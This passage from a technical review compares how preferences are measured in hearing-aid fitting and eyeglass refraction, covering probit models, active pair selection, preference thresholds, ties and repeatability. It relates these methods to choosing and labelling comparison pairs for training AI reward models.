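The parameter λ controls how smooth the function is. If x counts steps of 3 dB and λ is 2, the covariance is 0.78 between neighbouring levels and 0.11 between levels three steps apart. Evidence that a listener likes +3 dB therefore raises the estimate for +6 dB considerably and the estimate for +12 dB only slightly. The formula assumes that liking changes gradually and equally smoothly across the whole range, but it allows more than one peak.

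A second formula, called a probit likelihood, connects the function to the listener's choices:

P(a beats b) = Φ((f(a) − f(b))/(√2 σ))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and σ measures how inconsistent the listener's choices are. If f(a) exceeds f(b) by 1, a listener with σ = 1 chooses a over b about 76% of the time, and a listener with σ = 2 does so about 64% of the time. The curve is very similar to the Bradley-Terry curve used for reward models.

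The probit formula assumes that the listener's impression of each setting is its true value plus a random error, and that the errors are independent and have the same typical size throughout the session. These assumptions fail if the listener tires, changes their mind about what to listen for or favours whichever sound is played second.

Bayes' rule combines the two parts:

p(f | answers) ∝ p(answers | f) × p(f)

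A function gets a high probability if it is smooth and predicts the recorded answers well. The exact distribution over functions is hard to calculate, so Ni and colleagues approximate it with a normal distribution centred on the most probable function. The setting with the highest estimated liking becomes the personalised setting.

Ignatenko and colleagues, who work at the hearing-aid maker GN, use a more restrictive function that allows only one favourite. For a single control, it reduces to

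f(x) = −s|x − θ|

where θ is the favourite setting and s is the listener's sensitivity to changes. Liking falls at the same rate on both sides of θ. With only two unknowns per control, the program can narrow the search quickly, but it could not describe the two listeners in Franck and colleagues' study who had rival favourites.

### Choosing the next pair

Once a program has an estimate of f and of its uncertainty, it can choose which settings to play next. It has to balance trying settings that already look good against exploring ones whose estimates are still very uncertain.

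One rule is expected improvement. For each candidate x, the program computes

EI(x) = E[max(0, f(x) − f(best))]

which is the average amount by which x would beat the best setting so far, counting a worse setting as zero. A setting with a mediocre estimate can still score well if the estimate is very uncertain. Ignatenko and colleagues object that f(best) is itself only an estimate, so the search may not reach the listener's true favourite.

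Thompson sampling uses chance instead. In van de Laar and de Vries's version, a listener who dislikes the current sound presses a button, and the program draws a new setting θ̂ from its current beliefs:

θ̂ ~ p(θ | D)

where D is the data collected so far. The program tries settings about as often as it believes they are the listener's favourite. Early on the draws vary widely, and they settle down as evidence accumulates.

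Ignatenko and colleagues' own rule compares the previous winner with the challenger whose result would most reduce the program's uncertainty about the listener's answers. A comparison is of little use unless plausible versions of f predict different winners.

Ni and colleagues avoided having to choose which pairs to play. They assumed that a listener's preference for the gain in one frequency band does not depend on the gain in the others, so they could learn preferences for all five bands at the same time. Eight gain levels per band make only 28 pairs, few enough to play them all.

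### Real and simulated listeners

Ni and colleagues' sessions with eight real listeners took less than ten minutes, whereas an earlier method from the same group had needed about 200 comparisons and at least an hour. On average, the listeners then preferred their personalised settings six times as often as those from the DSL v5 formula, and they recognised words equally well with both. However, the personalised settings could differ from the formula's in overall volume as well as in balance, so part of the preference may have been for louder sound, as in Houben and Dreschler's study.

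Tasnim and colleagues describe a test of SoundSense Learn, a commercial method that learns from comparisons. Twenty people with hearing loss used it in 12 sound situations. It improved their ratings of sound quality, and of comfort in some situations, but did not significantly improve speech clarity.

Other evidence comes only from simulations. Ignatenko and colleagues tested their rule on simulated users, and van de Laar and de Vries did not include a clinical evaluation. Simulations can check whether a program recovers a known preference, but they make the program look better than it would with people, because the simulated user usually answers according to the same formula that the program uses to interpret the answers. Such a user has one stable favourite, never forgets the first sound and makes only the kind of random error that the formula includes. The listeners in the simplex studies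 differed from this simulated user in several ways at once.

Ni and colleagues also use a simulation to support their assumption that the bands are independent. Their simulated listener always preferred the gain curve closer to an ideal curve, and the program found the right level in each band. This shows that the shortcut works for a listener who follows this rule, but Houben and Dreschler's results for bass and treble give reason to doubt that real listeners do.

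### From one listener to many raters

A hearing-aid search looks for one person's favourite among a few gain settings on a grid. AI training has no such grid, because two chatbot answers can differ in facts, tone, length and layout at once, with no equivalent of a 5 dB step from one towards the other. An audiologist whose patients disagree about treble can also give each of them a different setting, whereas AI developers usually fit one reward model to the choices of many raters. If half of the raters want brief answers and half want long ones, the model will score the two as equally good.

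Group data can still help predict an individual's preferences. Tasnim and colleagues describe a method that used earlier listeners' choices as the starting estimate for a new listener, much as a prescription formula does, and then updated it with that listener's own answers. The method predicted preferences better than two other models.

An audiologist can stop comparing settings once the best one is clear, but a reward model has to rank bad answers as well as good ones. Researchers disagree about which pairs are most useful for training it.

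Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, favour pairs that are nearly tied. For each pair, their program estimates the difference in reward, d, and a margin of error, m. It then asks about the pair with the largest value of

m − |d|

Suppose one pair has an estimated difference of 2.0 with a margin of 1.5, and another has a difference of 0.2 with a margin of 0.6. The first difference lies between 0.5 and 3.5, so the winner is already clear. The second lies between −0.4 and 0.8, so either option could be better. Zhao and Jun's program therefore selects the second pair for the next comparison, while many existing methods would select the first because its margin is wider.

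The savings can be large in theory. Zhao and Jun constructed a case with d separate pairs (d is now a count), all with clear winners except one, whose difference is a small number ε. The number of labels their method needs grows roughly as d + 1/ε², compared with d/ε² for a method that uses only the margins. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 100 pairs with ε = 0.1 would take 200 labels instead of 10,000. Their program also needed fewer labels than existing methods on real preference data.

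The hearing studies suggest that when two settings are too similar, listeners may not hear any difference, and asking again then only collects more guesses. So the theory may be wrong to assume that raters lean slightly towards the better answer however small the difference is, and that enough repeated questions will reveal it. One remedy is to record how sure people are. Levitt, Neuman and Oden (1995), in *Combining ratings and paired comparisons in hearing aid evaluation*, report that adding a confidence rating to each choice makes paired comparison more efficient. The graded preference scales that some AI developers use can serve the same purpose.

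Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Zhao and Jun. They generated answers to each prompt with 30 language models, tried several rules for choosing two of the answers, and had another language model judge which was better. They then used these judgements to train a reward model and, separately, to train a chatbot by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the judgements without a separate reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

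| How the program chose the two answers | Chatbot | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| The pair with the most uncertain result | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two likely winners (Thompson sampling) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| A likely winner and a likely loser | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| The largest plausible difference in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Thompson sampling did worse than random choice on both measures. It was good at finding strong answers, as it would be at finding a good hearing-aid setting, but it often paired two strong answers, and the chatbot learned little from the contrast. With the two rules that selected for large differences, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better chatbot than 60,000 random pairs. The advantage was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the results from the full original dataset.

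These results do not directly refute Zhao and Jun, who wanted to predict the winner of every pair and leave open how a better reward model affects the chatbot trained on it. But a developer who wants a better chatbot has more reason to follow Melikidze and colleagues, who measured that outcome.

Choosing which pairs to compare does not always help, however. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained chatbots of up to 7 billion parameters on comparisons of their own answers. Their program picked the prompts where the chatbot's uncertainty was highest, then pairs of answers with a large estimated difference in reward. This gave no consistent advantage over random pairs and made each training cycle about 20 times as long. It made training more stable for one weak model, Gemma-2B, though. With one of the judges, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of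 12 points with random pairs and by less than half a point with chosen ones.

Oh and colleagues also looked for large differences, so the rule alone cannot explain why Melikidze and colleagues had more success. The range of available answers may explain it. Thirty models of different sizes produce some very good and some very poor answers to the same prompt, while a single chatbot's answers tend to be more alike.

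Both teams used AI judges instead of human raters, which raises the same problem as using simulated listeners. An AI judge can score thousands of answers without getting tired or forgetting the first one. People might benefit even more from pairs with large differences, because such pairs are easier to judge, but neither team tested this.

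## The smallest difference a person can judge

A comparison is informative only if the two options differ enough for the person to judge between them. Researchers measure this minimum difference in two ways. The just noticeable difference is the smallest change a person can reliably detect, and the preference threshold is the smallest change a person reliably judges as "better" or "worse". The preference threshold should be larger, because a listener can hear that a hearing aid sounds brighter without having an opinion on whether it sounds better.

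### Noticing a change in gain

*Discrimination of Gain Increments in Speech* (Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer, 2019) tested how much gain had to increase before 41 people with hearing-aid experience noticed. On each trial, the listener heard the same short sentence twice and answered "same" or "different". The two versions were identical in half of the trials. In the rest, one version had 5 to 20 dB more gain in part of the pitch range, or 1 to 4 dB more at all pitches.

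The unchanged pairs are essential, since a listener who always answered "different" would otherwise get a perfect score. Researchers compare how often the listener answers "different" to changed and to unchanged pairs. From these two rates they calculate d′ ("d-prime"), the size of the difference between two sounds relative to the random error in the listener's impression of each. A listener with a d′ of 0 cannot tell the sounds apart. Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer set the just noticeable difference at a d′ of 1. In a forced choice of the sound with more gain, such a listener would be right with probability

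P(correct) = Φ(d′/√2)

which is 76% for a d′ of 1 and 92% for a d′ of 2. This is the probit formula from the hearing-aid searches, with d′ in place of the difference in liking divided by σ.

The typical listener could just notice a change of 2.0 dB when it affected all pitches. When it affected only a broad band of pitches, the listener needed 3.7 dB for low pitches, 3.8 dB for middle ones and 6.8 dB for high ones. In bands half as wide, the smallest noticeable change was between 6 and 10 dB. Listeners also differed widely. At high pitches, a quarter needed more than 9 dB, and neither age nor experience with hearing aids explained the variation.

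In an earlier experiment, Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer used steady noise instead of speech and found that listeners could judge smaller differences, about 2.8 dB for most single bands and 1.5 dB for all pitches together. Speech has little energy in any one band at any moment, so the listener hears the change only briefly. An audiologist who asks "how does that sound?" is therefore asking the patient to judge the change from speech, which is one of the harder sounds to judge it by.

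### From noticing to preferring

Whitmer and colleagues measured preference thresholds in 29 adults from the same group of listeners, with a median age of 68. They heard a recorded Sherlock Holmes story through headphones in pairs of consecutive segments, each lasting 2, 4 or 6 seconds. The first segment had the listener's usual or prescribed gain. In the second, the researchers raised or lowered the gain by 6 or 12 dB in one of three frequency bands, or left it unchanged. The listener said whether the second segment was better, worse or no different. With 13 gain conditions, three durations and ten repeats, each person judged 390 pairs.

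Whitmer and colleagues fitted a curve to each listener's answers and set the threshold at the change the listener called "better" or "worse" 55% of the time. The table gives the average thresholds in dB, including those from a previous experiment with single sentences averaging 1.6 seconds. The first column of numbers gives the median just noticeable differences for the same kind of sentence. Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer measured these only for increases.

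| Change in gain | Just noticeable, sentences | Preference, sentences | Preference, 2 s | Preference, 4 s | Preference, 6 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More at low pitches | 3.7 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| More at middle pitches | 3.8 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| More at high pitches | 6.8 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Less at low pitches | – | 5.3 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Less at middle pitches | – | 8.1 | 9.8 | 8.0 | 7.1 |
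| Less at high pitches | – | 11.0 | 12.3 | 12.5 | 11.6 |

With single sentences, listeners needed 2 to 3 dB more to express a preference than to notice a change. Part of this gap may come from listeners' caution about reporting a difference. In the sentence experiment, they pressed "no difference" for 94% of the pairs that contained no change. Under the usual model of such tasks, someone who answers "better" or "worse" to 55% of changed pairs but only 6% of unchanged ones has a d′ of nearly 3, far above the 1 that defines a just noticeable difference. A stricter standard raises any threshold. In the noise experiment, which did not ask about preferences, raising the required d′ from 1 to 2 increased the threshold from about 3 dB to about 5 dB.

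The "no difference" button is also ambiguous, because a listener who heard the change but liked both versions equally had no other button for that answer. A listener who answered "better" five times and "worse" five times would be well above the preference threshold without having a stable preference.

Listeners could judge smaller differences when the segments were longer, though the benefit shrank as length increased. Thresholds fell by about 0.8 dB per extra second between 2 and 4 seconds, and by about 0.4 dB per extra second between 4 and 6 seconds. Only the threshold for cuts at high pitches did not improve. The share of changes that a listener judged reliably, giving the same answer at least seven times out of ten, rose from a median of 67% at 2 seconds to 75% at 4 seconds and then stayed there. Agreement between listeners followed the same pattern. People with lower scores on a test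 of working memory gained the most from extra time.

These thresholds are approximate, despite the decimals. The smallest change in the experiment was 6 dB, so a threshold of 3.0 or 4.2 dB depends on the shape of the fitted curve between 0 and 6 dB. The thresholds above 12 dB are larger than any change anyone heard.

### Preferences without a change

When the gain stayed the same, listeners still answered "better" or "worse" in 16% of trials, up from 6% when the material had been repeated sentences. Whitmer and colleagues attribute the increase to the use of a story. Its consecutive segments contain different words, so a listener may prefer one segment for reasons unrelated to the gain.

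This hardly affected the thresholds, which rose by only 0.4 dB on average when Whitmer and colleagues recalculated them with the lower rate of false preferences. It matters more in a clinic, where the audiologist also keeps talking, so the patient never hears the same sound twice. Researchers can estimate how many preferences are false because they have ten answers per condition. The audiologist has only one, and cannot tell from it whether the patient is reacting to the new setting or to the new sentence.

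The changes that audiologists make are also often too small to judge. Whitmer and colleagues found thresholds of roughly 3 to 6 dB for increases and 5 to 12 dB for cuts, even with 6 seconds of speech, and describe these as well above common troubleshooting adjustments. According to Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer, no guideline specifies how large an adjustment should be. Guidelines do allow the gain measured in the ear to miss the formula's target by up to 5 dB in each band, about as much as many listeners need before they express a preference. Paired-comparison searches have the same problem. Kuk and Pape used steps of about 5 dB, which were close to the threshold for low pitches but below it for high ones.

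Whitmer and colleagues advise audiologists to make larger changes, to say more than a few words after each one, and to be cautious about instant reactions to small changes. They also suggest letting patients adjust the sound themselves. Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer recommend starting with large steps so the patient knows what to listen for, then using smaller ones if necessary for comfort and audibility. A change of 2 dB at high pitches may still help someone hear, but the audiologist needs a reason for it other than the patient's immediate answer.

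### The smallest lens change

Optometrists have used lens steps of 0.25 D since about 1900. *Theoretical derivation and clinical validation of the resolution limit of human eye* reports that people can notice a change one fifth as large. The argument starts from optics. When a lens moves the focus off the retina, a point of light spreads into a small disc, and the eye should be able to register the blur once the disc is as wide as one of the retina's light-sensitive cone cells. For an eye with a total power of A dioptres, a pupil x millimetres wide and cones B thousandths of a millimetre wide, the smallest noticeable change is

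y = A × B/(1000 × x)

For an eye with a power of 60 D, cones 0.003 mm wide and a 4 mm pupil, y is 0.045 D, which the researchers rounded to 0.05 D.

They then tested 119 short-sighted adults, with an average age of 24, on the red-green chart. Starting from the lens at which both sides looked equally clear, the examiner changed the sphere by 0.05 D and asked whether one side had become clearer. If the participant saw no change, the examiner went back and tried a larger step. With their right eye, 98% of participants noticed a change of 0.05 D or less towards plus power, and 79% noticed a change that small towards minus power.

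The published procedure includes no trials in which the lens stayed the same, so a participant who expected a change and always reported one would have received the best possible score. The result also fits poorly with the red-green measurements by Gantz and colleagues, in which the switch from red to green took 0.63 D on average, compared with about 0.11 D in the newer study.

The chart makes the task easier than an ordinary lens comparison because the patient can look from one colour to the other without having to remember anything. For blur in general, *Blur Unblurred* notes that below about 0.25 D, factors other than defocus become more important. The finer steps improved acuity by only one or two letters. The usual 0.25 D step may therefore be larger than the smallest difference the eye can detect in ideal conditions, but still a sensible size for asking "one or two?"

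### Blind choices between two prescriptions

Many patients can have no preference between two whole prescriptions that differ by more than one lens step. Durr, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of eyeglass prescriptions from a low-cost wavefront autorefractor*, tested 708 patients in southern India, 506 at a city hospital and 202 at a rural centre. Each patient received one prescription from an experienced examiner and one from a portable machine. A second examiner, who had taken neither measurement, showed the patient both prescriptions in trial lenses, labelled A and B at random, and asked which was better or whether the patient had no preference.

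| Age | No preference | Preferred the examiner's | Preferred the machine's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 40 (438 patients) | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| 41 to 70 (270 patients) | 30% | 46% | 24% |
| All | 25% | 42% | 33% |

The spherical equivalents of the two prescriptions differed by 0.48 D on average, almost two lens steps, yet a quarter of the patients did not mind which they got. The differences varied widely, though, so these may have been the patients whose two prescriptions were nearly alike. Acuity was only about one letter better with the examiner's prescription.

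Ohlendorf, Leube and Wahl (2020), in *Advancing Digital Workflows for Refractive Error Measurements*, had 100 adults choose between three corrections shown in quick succession. One came straight from a machine, one had its sphere refined using the patient's answers, and one had both sphere and cylinder refined that way. The adults chose the machine's correction 32% of the time, the partly refined one 31% and the fully refined one 23%. The remaining 14% or so saw no difference.

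The full examination took the most questions and produced the least popular lenses. Ohlendorf and colleagues think patients liked the machine's correction because its extra minus power, about 0.35 D more than in the refined corrections, gave letters slightly more contrast. Optometrists learn to resist this preference for darker letters when they set the sphere. The patients could evidently tell the lenses apart, but they may have chosen more for contrast on a letter chart than for suitability for daily wear. All three researchers had ties to Zeiss, the lens maker whose equipment they used. They do not state whether patients knew which correction was which.

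### The dispute over forced choice

The argument for forced choice is that people can know more than they are willing to report. A cautious listener presses "no difference" unless the change is obvious, while a bolder one with the same hearing presses "better" at the slightest hint. A forced choice removes this effect of temperament and can reveal weak impressions. A listener with a d′ of only 0.3 would probably call most pairs the same, but would correctly pick the sound with more gain 58% of the time if forced to choose.

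A researcher would need about 275 comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 58% from pure guessing by the usual statistical standard. An audiologist will never collect that many for a single pair of settings. An AI developer could in principle, by asking many raters about the same two responses, but if only one rater judges each pair, a guess is recorded as a full win for one response.

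The Indian lens study illustrates how guesses would change a result. Among the 530 patients with a preference, 56% chose the examiner's prescription. If the other 178 had been forced to choose and had split evenly, the figure would have fallen to about 55%. The result would be almost the same, but the clinic could not tell from it that a quarter of the patients had no preference and could take whichever glasses were cheaper or quicker to make.

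Punch, Rakerd and Amlani (2001), in *Paired-Comparison Hearing Aid Preferences*, tested both methods on fifteen people with normal hearing. The listeners heard speech in background noise with nine different balances between low and high pitches. They judged every pair for how easy the speech was to understand, once with a forced choice and once with a third option of "no preference". Both methods tended to lead to the same favourite, but listeners chose it significantly more reliably when they could answer "no preference".

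Amlani (2003) later found no substantial advantage in offering a "no preference" option when listeners compared microphones and rooms. Listeners rarely used it, which suggests that they could hear the differences easily. The two results are compatible, because the option makes little difference when the alternatives are easy to tell apart and is most useful near the threshold, where a forced choice would produce the most guesses. However, the study by Punch and colleagues had only fifteen listeners, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

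The confidence ratings that Levitt and colleagues used are a compromise. They preserve weak impressions that a "no difference" button would hide, as long as people rate their confidence sensibly.

The third option also makes no-change trials, in which the two things compared are identical, more useful. If the person must choose one, these trials can reveal a habit such as always picking the second, but a person without such a habit splits their answers evenly. With a "no difference" button, the same trials show how often that person reports a preference that has no basis.

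### What raters of AI responses may answer

AI developers also have to choose whether raters can report a tie, and their rating scales differ on this. A developer who allows ties then has to decide what to do with them in training.

The simplest option is to discard pairs that are too close to judge. This keeps guesses out of the data, but it also removes the evidence that some responses are about equally good. The reward model then learns only from pairs with a clear winner and may become too confident about close ones.

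A second option is the half-votes that Christiano and colleagues used. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, half-votes give a tie a penalty of 0.69 if the two rewards are equal, 0.81 if they differ by 1 and 1.55 if they differ by 3, so training pulls the two rewards together. This is right if the rater found the responses equally good, but wrong if the rater reported a tie because they could not check the facts, or because one response was more accurate and the other clearer. Christiano and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding the pairs that people could not compare.

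A third approach is to predict ties directly. In 1967 the statisticians Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry formula with a threshold, τ. If d is the reward of A minus the reward of B, then

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−(d − τ)))

P(B preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(d + τ))

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With τ = 1, the formula predicts a tie 46% of the time when the rewards are equal, 38% when they differ by 1 and 10% when they differ by 3. Here τ works much like a preference threshold, since raters choose A half of the time when A's reward exceeds B's by exactly τ. A developer can estimate it from the same data as the rewards. But a single τ assumes that all raters are equally cautious, and the hearing studies suggest that people differ widely in the change they need.

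Strength scales preserve more information, but developers often throw it away. Lambert's textbook describes the most common practice as reducing graded answers to a winner and a loser, so that "slightly better" counts as much as "much better". Meta made use of the grades when it trained its Llama 2 models in 2023. It subtracted a margin, m, from the difference in reward, which changed the penalty for each pair to

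−log(1/(1 + exp(−(r_winner − r_loser − m))))

The margin was larger when the rater had reported a stronger preference. If the winner's reward is 1 higher, the penalty is 0.31 with no margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so training pushes the two rewards further apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 in 2024 because it helped less as the data grew. It also filtered out pairs with similar responses. The filtering is consistent with the results of Melikidze and colleagues, whose best chatbots learned from pairs with large differences in quality.

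None of these methods measures how large a difference raters can judge, and there is no unit for it like the decibel or dioptre. Developers could still use no-change trials. Raters would easily spot two identical answers, so a developer could instead show them two answers with the same content in different words, much as Whitmer and colleagues played two different segments of a story at the same gain. The share of raters who report a clear preference would indicate how much wording alone influences their choices. Because wording can make an answer better, the developer would have to use equally clear paraphrases, and the result would not be a pure measure of error.

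## Whether patients make the same choice twice

A patient can answer the same lens comparison differently on two days and still get the same glasses, because one changed answer near the end of an examination usually moves the prescription by a single step or not at all. Repeatability can therefore refer to a single comparison, a whole examination, or an examination repeated by a different examiner. Patients can answer single comparisons inconsistently and still get similar prescriptions when the examination is repeated, even by a different examiner.

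### Repeating one comparison

The simplest measure is test-retest agreement, the share of comparisons that a person answers the same way the second time. Someone who guesses evenly among the possible answers will still give the same answer twice 50% of the time when there are two options and 33% of the time when there are three.

Weak preferences raise these figures very little. If a person picks option A with probability p each time, two separate answers agree with probability

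p² + (1 − p)²

A person who picks A 70% of the time will make the same choice twice in 58% of repeated comparisons, hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing. For a person who picks A 90% of the time, the figure is 82%. If everyone's preferences are equally strong, 80% agreement therefore means that each person picks their favourite in about 89% of comparisons.

To tell whether someone was guessing about a particular pair, the researcher has to repeat it and calculate how likely a guesser would be to give the same answer that often. Punch and Parker discussed measurement error in these terms in *Pairwise Listener Preferences in Hearing Aid Evaluation* (1981), and Kuk and Lau applied the binomial distribution to paired comparisons in 1995. This distribution gives the probability of choosing an option any given number of times when someone answers the same question repeatedly and independently.

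Suppose a listener hears a pair ten times and can answer "better", "worse" or "no difference". There are 120 ways to place seven "better" answers among the ten, 45 ways to place eight, 10 ways to place nine and one way to place ten. Each of the remaining answers can be either of the other two. The probability that a guesser gives any one answer at least seven times is

3 × (120 × 2³ + 45 × 2² + 10 × 2 + 1)/3¹⁰ ≈ 0.059

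or about 6%. If the listener has only two answers to choose from, the probability is

2 × (120 + 45 + 10 + 1)/2¹⁰ ≈ 0.34

| Identical answers out of ten | Guessing between two answers | Guessing among three answers |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 34% | 6% |
| 8 or more | 11% | 1% |
| 9 or more | 2% | 0.1% |

Whitmer and colleagues counted a listener's judgments as reliable if at least seven out of ten were the same. That standard is reasonable with three buttons but far too lenient for a forced choice between two options, where a third of guessers would meet it. To let fewer than 5% of guessers pass, a researcher has to require nine identical answers, which excludes many real preferences. A listener who picks A 70% of the time gives at least nine identical answers in only 15% of sets of ten, and one who picks A 90% of the time does so in 74%.

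The 6% figure also holds only if guessers use the three buttons equally often. A cautious listener who presses "no difference" 80% of the time, whatever is playing, gives seven or more identical answers in 88% of sets. This listener is consistent but has shown no preference, so a researcher should count consistent "no difference" answers separately from consistent "better" or "worse" answers.

A person's favourite among several options can be more stable than their answers to single pairs. Punch and colleagues had listeners compare nine frequency responses in pairs, so each response appeared in eight of the 36 comparisons. Reliability was high overall, both within and between sessions. If a listener guesses on one close pair, the favourite usually still wins most of its other comparisons.

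Punch and Parker warned against relying on consistency alone. They concluded that paired comparisons could not replace the usual hearing-aid tests until listeners' judgments of which aid made speech clearer agreed more closely with how well they understood speech when tested.

### Repeating a hearing-aid search

In Kuk and Pape's study, 80% of listeners reached nearly the same setting twice, and repeating every comparison three times helped them do so. For example, if a listener picks the setting they prefer 80% of the time and the majority of three answers decides, the search moves in the right direction about 90% of the time.

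Two searches that start at the same gains and move in small steps may end close together partly because neither has gone far. Kuk and Lau's version, as described in *Feasibility of hearing aid gain self-adjustment using speech recognition* (Yun, Shen and Zhang, 2022), started at the gains from the NAL-R formula and stopped after three reversals.

Yun and colleagues avoided this by starting each run at random gains between −30 and +30 dB in each of six pitch bands. Their 20 listeners, all young and with normal hearing, heard continuous speech and turned a knob until they liked the sound. They made 50 adjustments per run, with up to 15 seconds for each. In one procedure, the knob changed all six bands at once in a random combination, and in the other it changed one randomly chosen band. Yun and colleagues discarded the first ten adjustments and averaged the other 40 to get each listener's preferred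 gains.

Ten of the listeners returned at least a week later. On average, their two results differed by more than 10 dB per band with both procedures, whether or not there was background noise. The other ten completed two runs in one session, and their two results differed only slightly less. By comparison, Yun and colleagues put the usual variation in repeated measurements of a hearing aid's gain in the ear at 2 to 7 dB.

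The difference looks smaller in wider bands. When Yun and colleagues averaged the three lower bands and the three upper bands separately for the listeners tested in one session, the two runs differed by 5.4 dB at low pitches and 5.9 dB at high pitches. Averaging three independent errors divides their typical size by √3, or about 1.7, so a 10 dB difference in each narrow band would shrink to about 5.8 dB, close to both measured differences.

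Listeners with hearing loss are about as consistent. In *Self-Adjusted Amplification Parameters Produce Large Between-Subject Variability and Preserve Speech Intelligibility* (2018), Nelson and colleagues had 30 people with mild to moderate hearing loss adjust their own gain in quiet and in several kinds of noise. According to Yun and colleagues, repeated adjustments in one session differed by an average of 5.6 dB at low pitches and 6.9 dB at high pitches. Vaisberg and colleagues reported that 93% of participants came within two adjustment steps, or less than 12 dB, of their first result at low pitches, 83% at middle pitches and 71% at high pitches.

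Because 5 to 7 dB is an average, some listeners' two runs differed by much more. If the differences follow a normal distribution, 95% of them lie within about 2.5 times their average size, so two runs by the same listener could differ by as much as 13 to 17 dB in a wide band, depending on the study and the pitch. That is above the thresholds of roughly 3 to 12 dB at which listeners expressed a preference after 6 seconds of speech. The average difference is within the range of those thresholds, so for many listeners both results may sound about equally good.

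Nelson and colleagues nevertheless described their listeners as consistent, because the listeners differed so much from one another. Whether a variation of 6 dB matters depends on how large those differences are. A single run is enough to distinguish someone who wants a lot of treble from someone who wants little if people's favourite gains are spread over 30 dB. But if their favourites all lie within 6 dB of the formula, a single run mostly measures noise, and the audiologist would do better to keep the formula's setting.

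### Putting the lens studies on one basis

Eye researchers report repeatability in several ways that are easy to confuse. The basic quantity is the within-subject standard deviation, s, which is the typical distance between one measurement of an eye and the average of many measurements of that eye.

Suppose three refractions of one eye give spherical equivalents of −2.00, −2.25 and −2.50 D. Their average is −2.25 D, and the deviations from it are +0.25, 0 and −0.25 D. The squared deviations add up to 0.125. Dividing by 2, one less than the number of measurements, gives a variance of 0.0625, and its square root gives s = 0.25 D. The divisor is 2 because three measurements always lie closer to their own average than to the eye's true average. In a study of many eyes, researchers average the variances before taking the square root.

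Two limits follow from s, provided the errors are roughly normal:

- 1.96 × s: in 95% of cases, one measurement lies within this distance of the eye's true average.
- 1.96 × 1.414 × s: in 95% of cases, two measurements lie within this distance of each other.

Because both measurements contain error, their difference has twice the variance of a single measurement, which makes the second limit √2 times the first. With s = 0.25 D, the limits are 0.49 D and 0.69 D.

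Researchers sometimes confuse the limit for the error in one measurement with the limit for the difference between two. In a 1998 study by Bullimore and colleagues, two optometrists examined 86 people. *Steps towards Smarter Solutions in Optometry and Ophthalmology* (Ohlendorf, Leube and Wahl, 2016) gives the study's limit as 0.78 D. *Interexaminer reproducibility for subjective refractions for an ametropic participant* (Mathebula and Rubin, 2022) gives it as 1.10 D, which is 0.78 multiplied by 1.414. If 0.78 D was already the limit for the difference between two optometrists, the 1.10 D figure counts the second optometrist's error twice.

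The largest recent set of repeated measurements comes from a German eye-surgery clinic. Langenbucher, Wendelstein and colleagues (2026) analysed 175 short-sighted eyes of 91 patients in *Variation in Manifest Subjective Refraction in a Population Screened for Refractive Surgery*. Three optometrists from a team of four examined each eye on different days, in the same room and with the same routine. They report a "precision" of about 0.26 D for the spherical equivalent. However, they divided the squared deviations by 3 instead of 2 and averaged the eyes' standard deviations instead of their variances, and both choices make the figure smaller. The measurements deviated from each eye's average with a standard deviation of 0.169 D, which corresponds to an s of about 0.21 D.

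Other studies kept more conditions constant. Rosenfield and Chiu (1995) had the same examiner refract 12 people on five occasions, and Ohlendorf and colleagues cite 95% limits of ±0.29 D around each person's average. In the self-refraction study by Salvador-Roger and colleagues, the corresponding limits for three consecutive runs were ±0.38 D.

In a 2016 study, Ohlendorf and colleagues had the same examiner refract each person with a trial frame, a manual phoropter and a digital phoropter. One examiner tested 36 people and another tested a different group of 38. The instruments hid the lens powers and earlier results, so the examiners could not aim for the same answer again. The limits of agreement between two methods ranged from ±0.45 to ±0.65 D. These limits also include any variation caused by changing instruments.

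The table shows these results converted to the same three quantities, along with two studies, described below, in which many optometrists examined the same patient. All values are for the sphere or spherical equivalent, in dioptres.

| What changed between measurements | s | Limit for one measurement | Limit for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasion, same examiner (12 people) | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
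| Nothing, self-refraction three times in a row (66 people) | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Instrument, same examiner (36 and 38 people) | 0.16–0.23 | 0.32–0.46 | 0.45–0.65 |
| Examiner and day (175 eyes) | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Examiner, 40 optometrists (one eye with almost no refractive error) | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Examiner, 50 optometrists (one patient, left eye) | 0.40 | 0.79 | 1.12 |
| Examiner, 50 optometrists (same patient, right eye) | 0.62 | 1.21 | 1.71 |

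For ordinary eyes, two refractions usually agree within two or three lens steps. If a patient's prescription changes from −2.00 to −2.50 D between visits, the eye may not have changed. Langenbucher and colleagues advise clinicians to average two or three refractions before surgery and to give little weight to differences below 0.25 D. If the errors are independent and s = 0.21 D, averaging three refractions reduces the limit for the result from 0.41 to 0.24 D.

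The software that Salah-Mabed and colleagues tested agreed with an expert optometrist to within about 0.55 D, similar to the 0.57 D between two experienced optometrists in the German clinic. A difference of 0.50 D between the software and the expert is therefore not evidence that the software, rather than the expert, made the error. This argument is weaker for the two faster programs in the other trial, because the limits of agreement for the one with fogging reached 0.8 to 0.9 D.

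Correlations can make repeatability look better than it is. Ohlendorf and colleagues report intraclass correlations above 0.9 between their three methods. In its simplest form, this statistic is

variance between people/(variance between people + s²)

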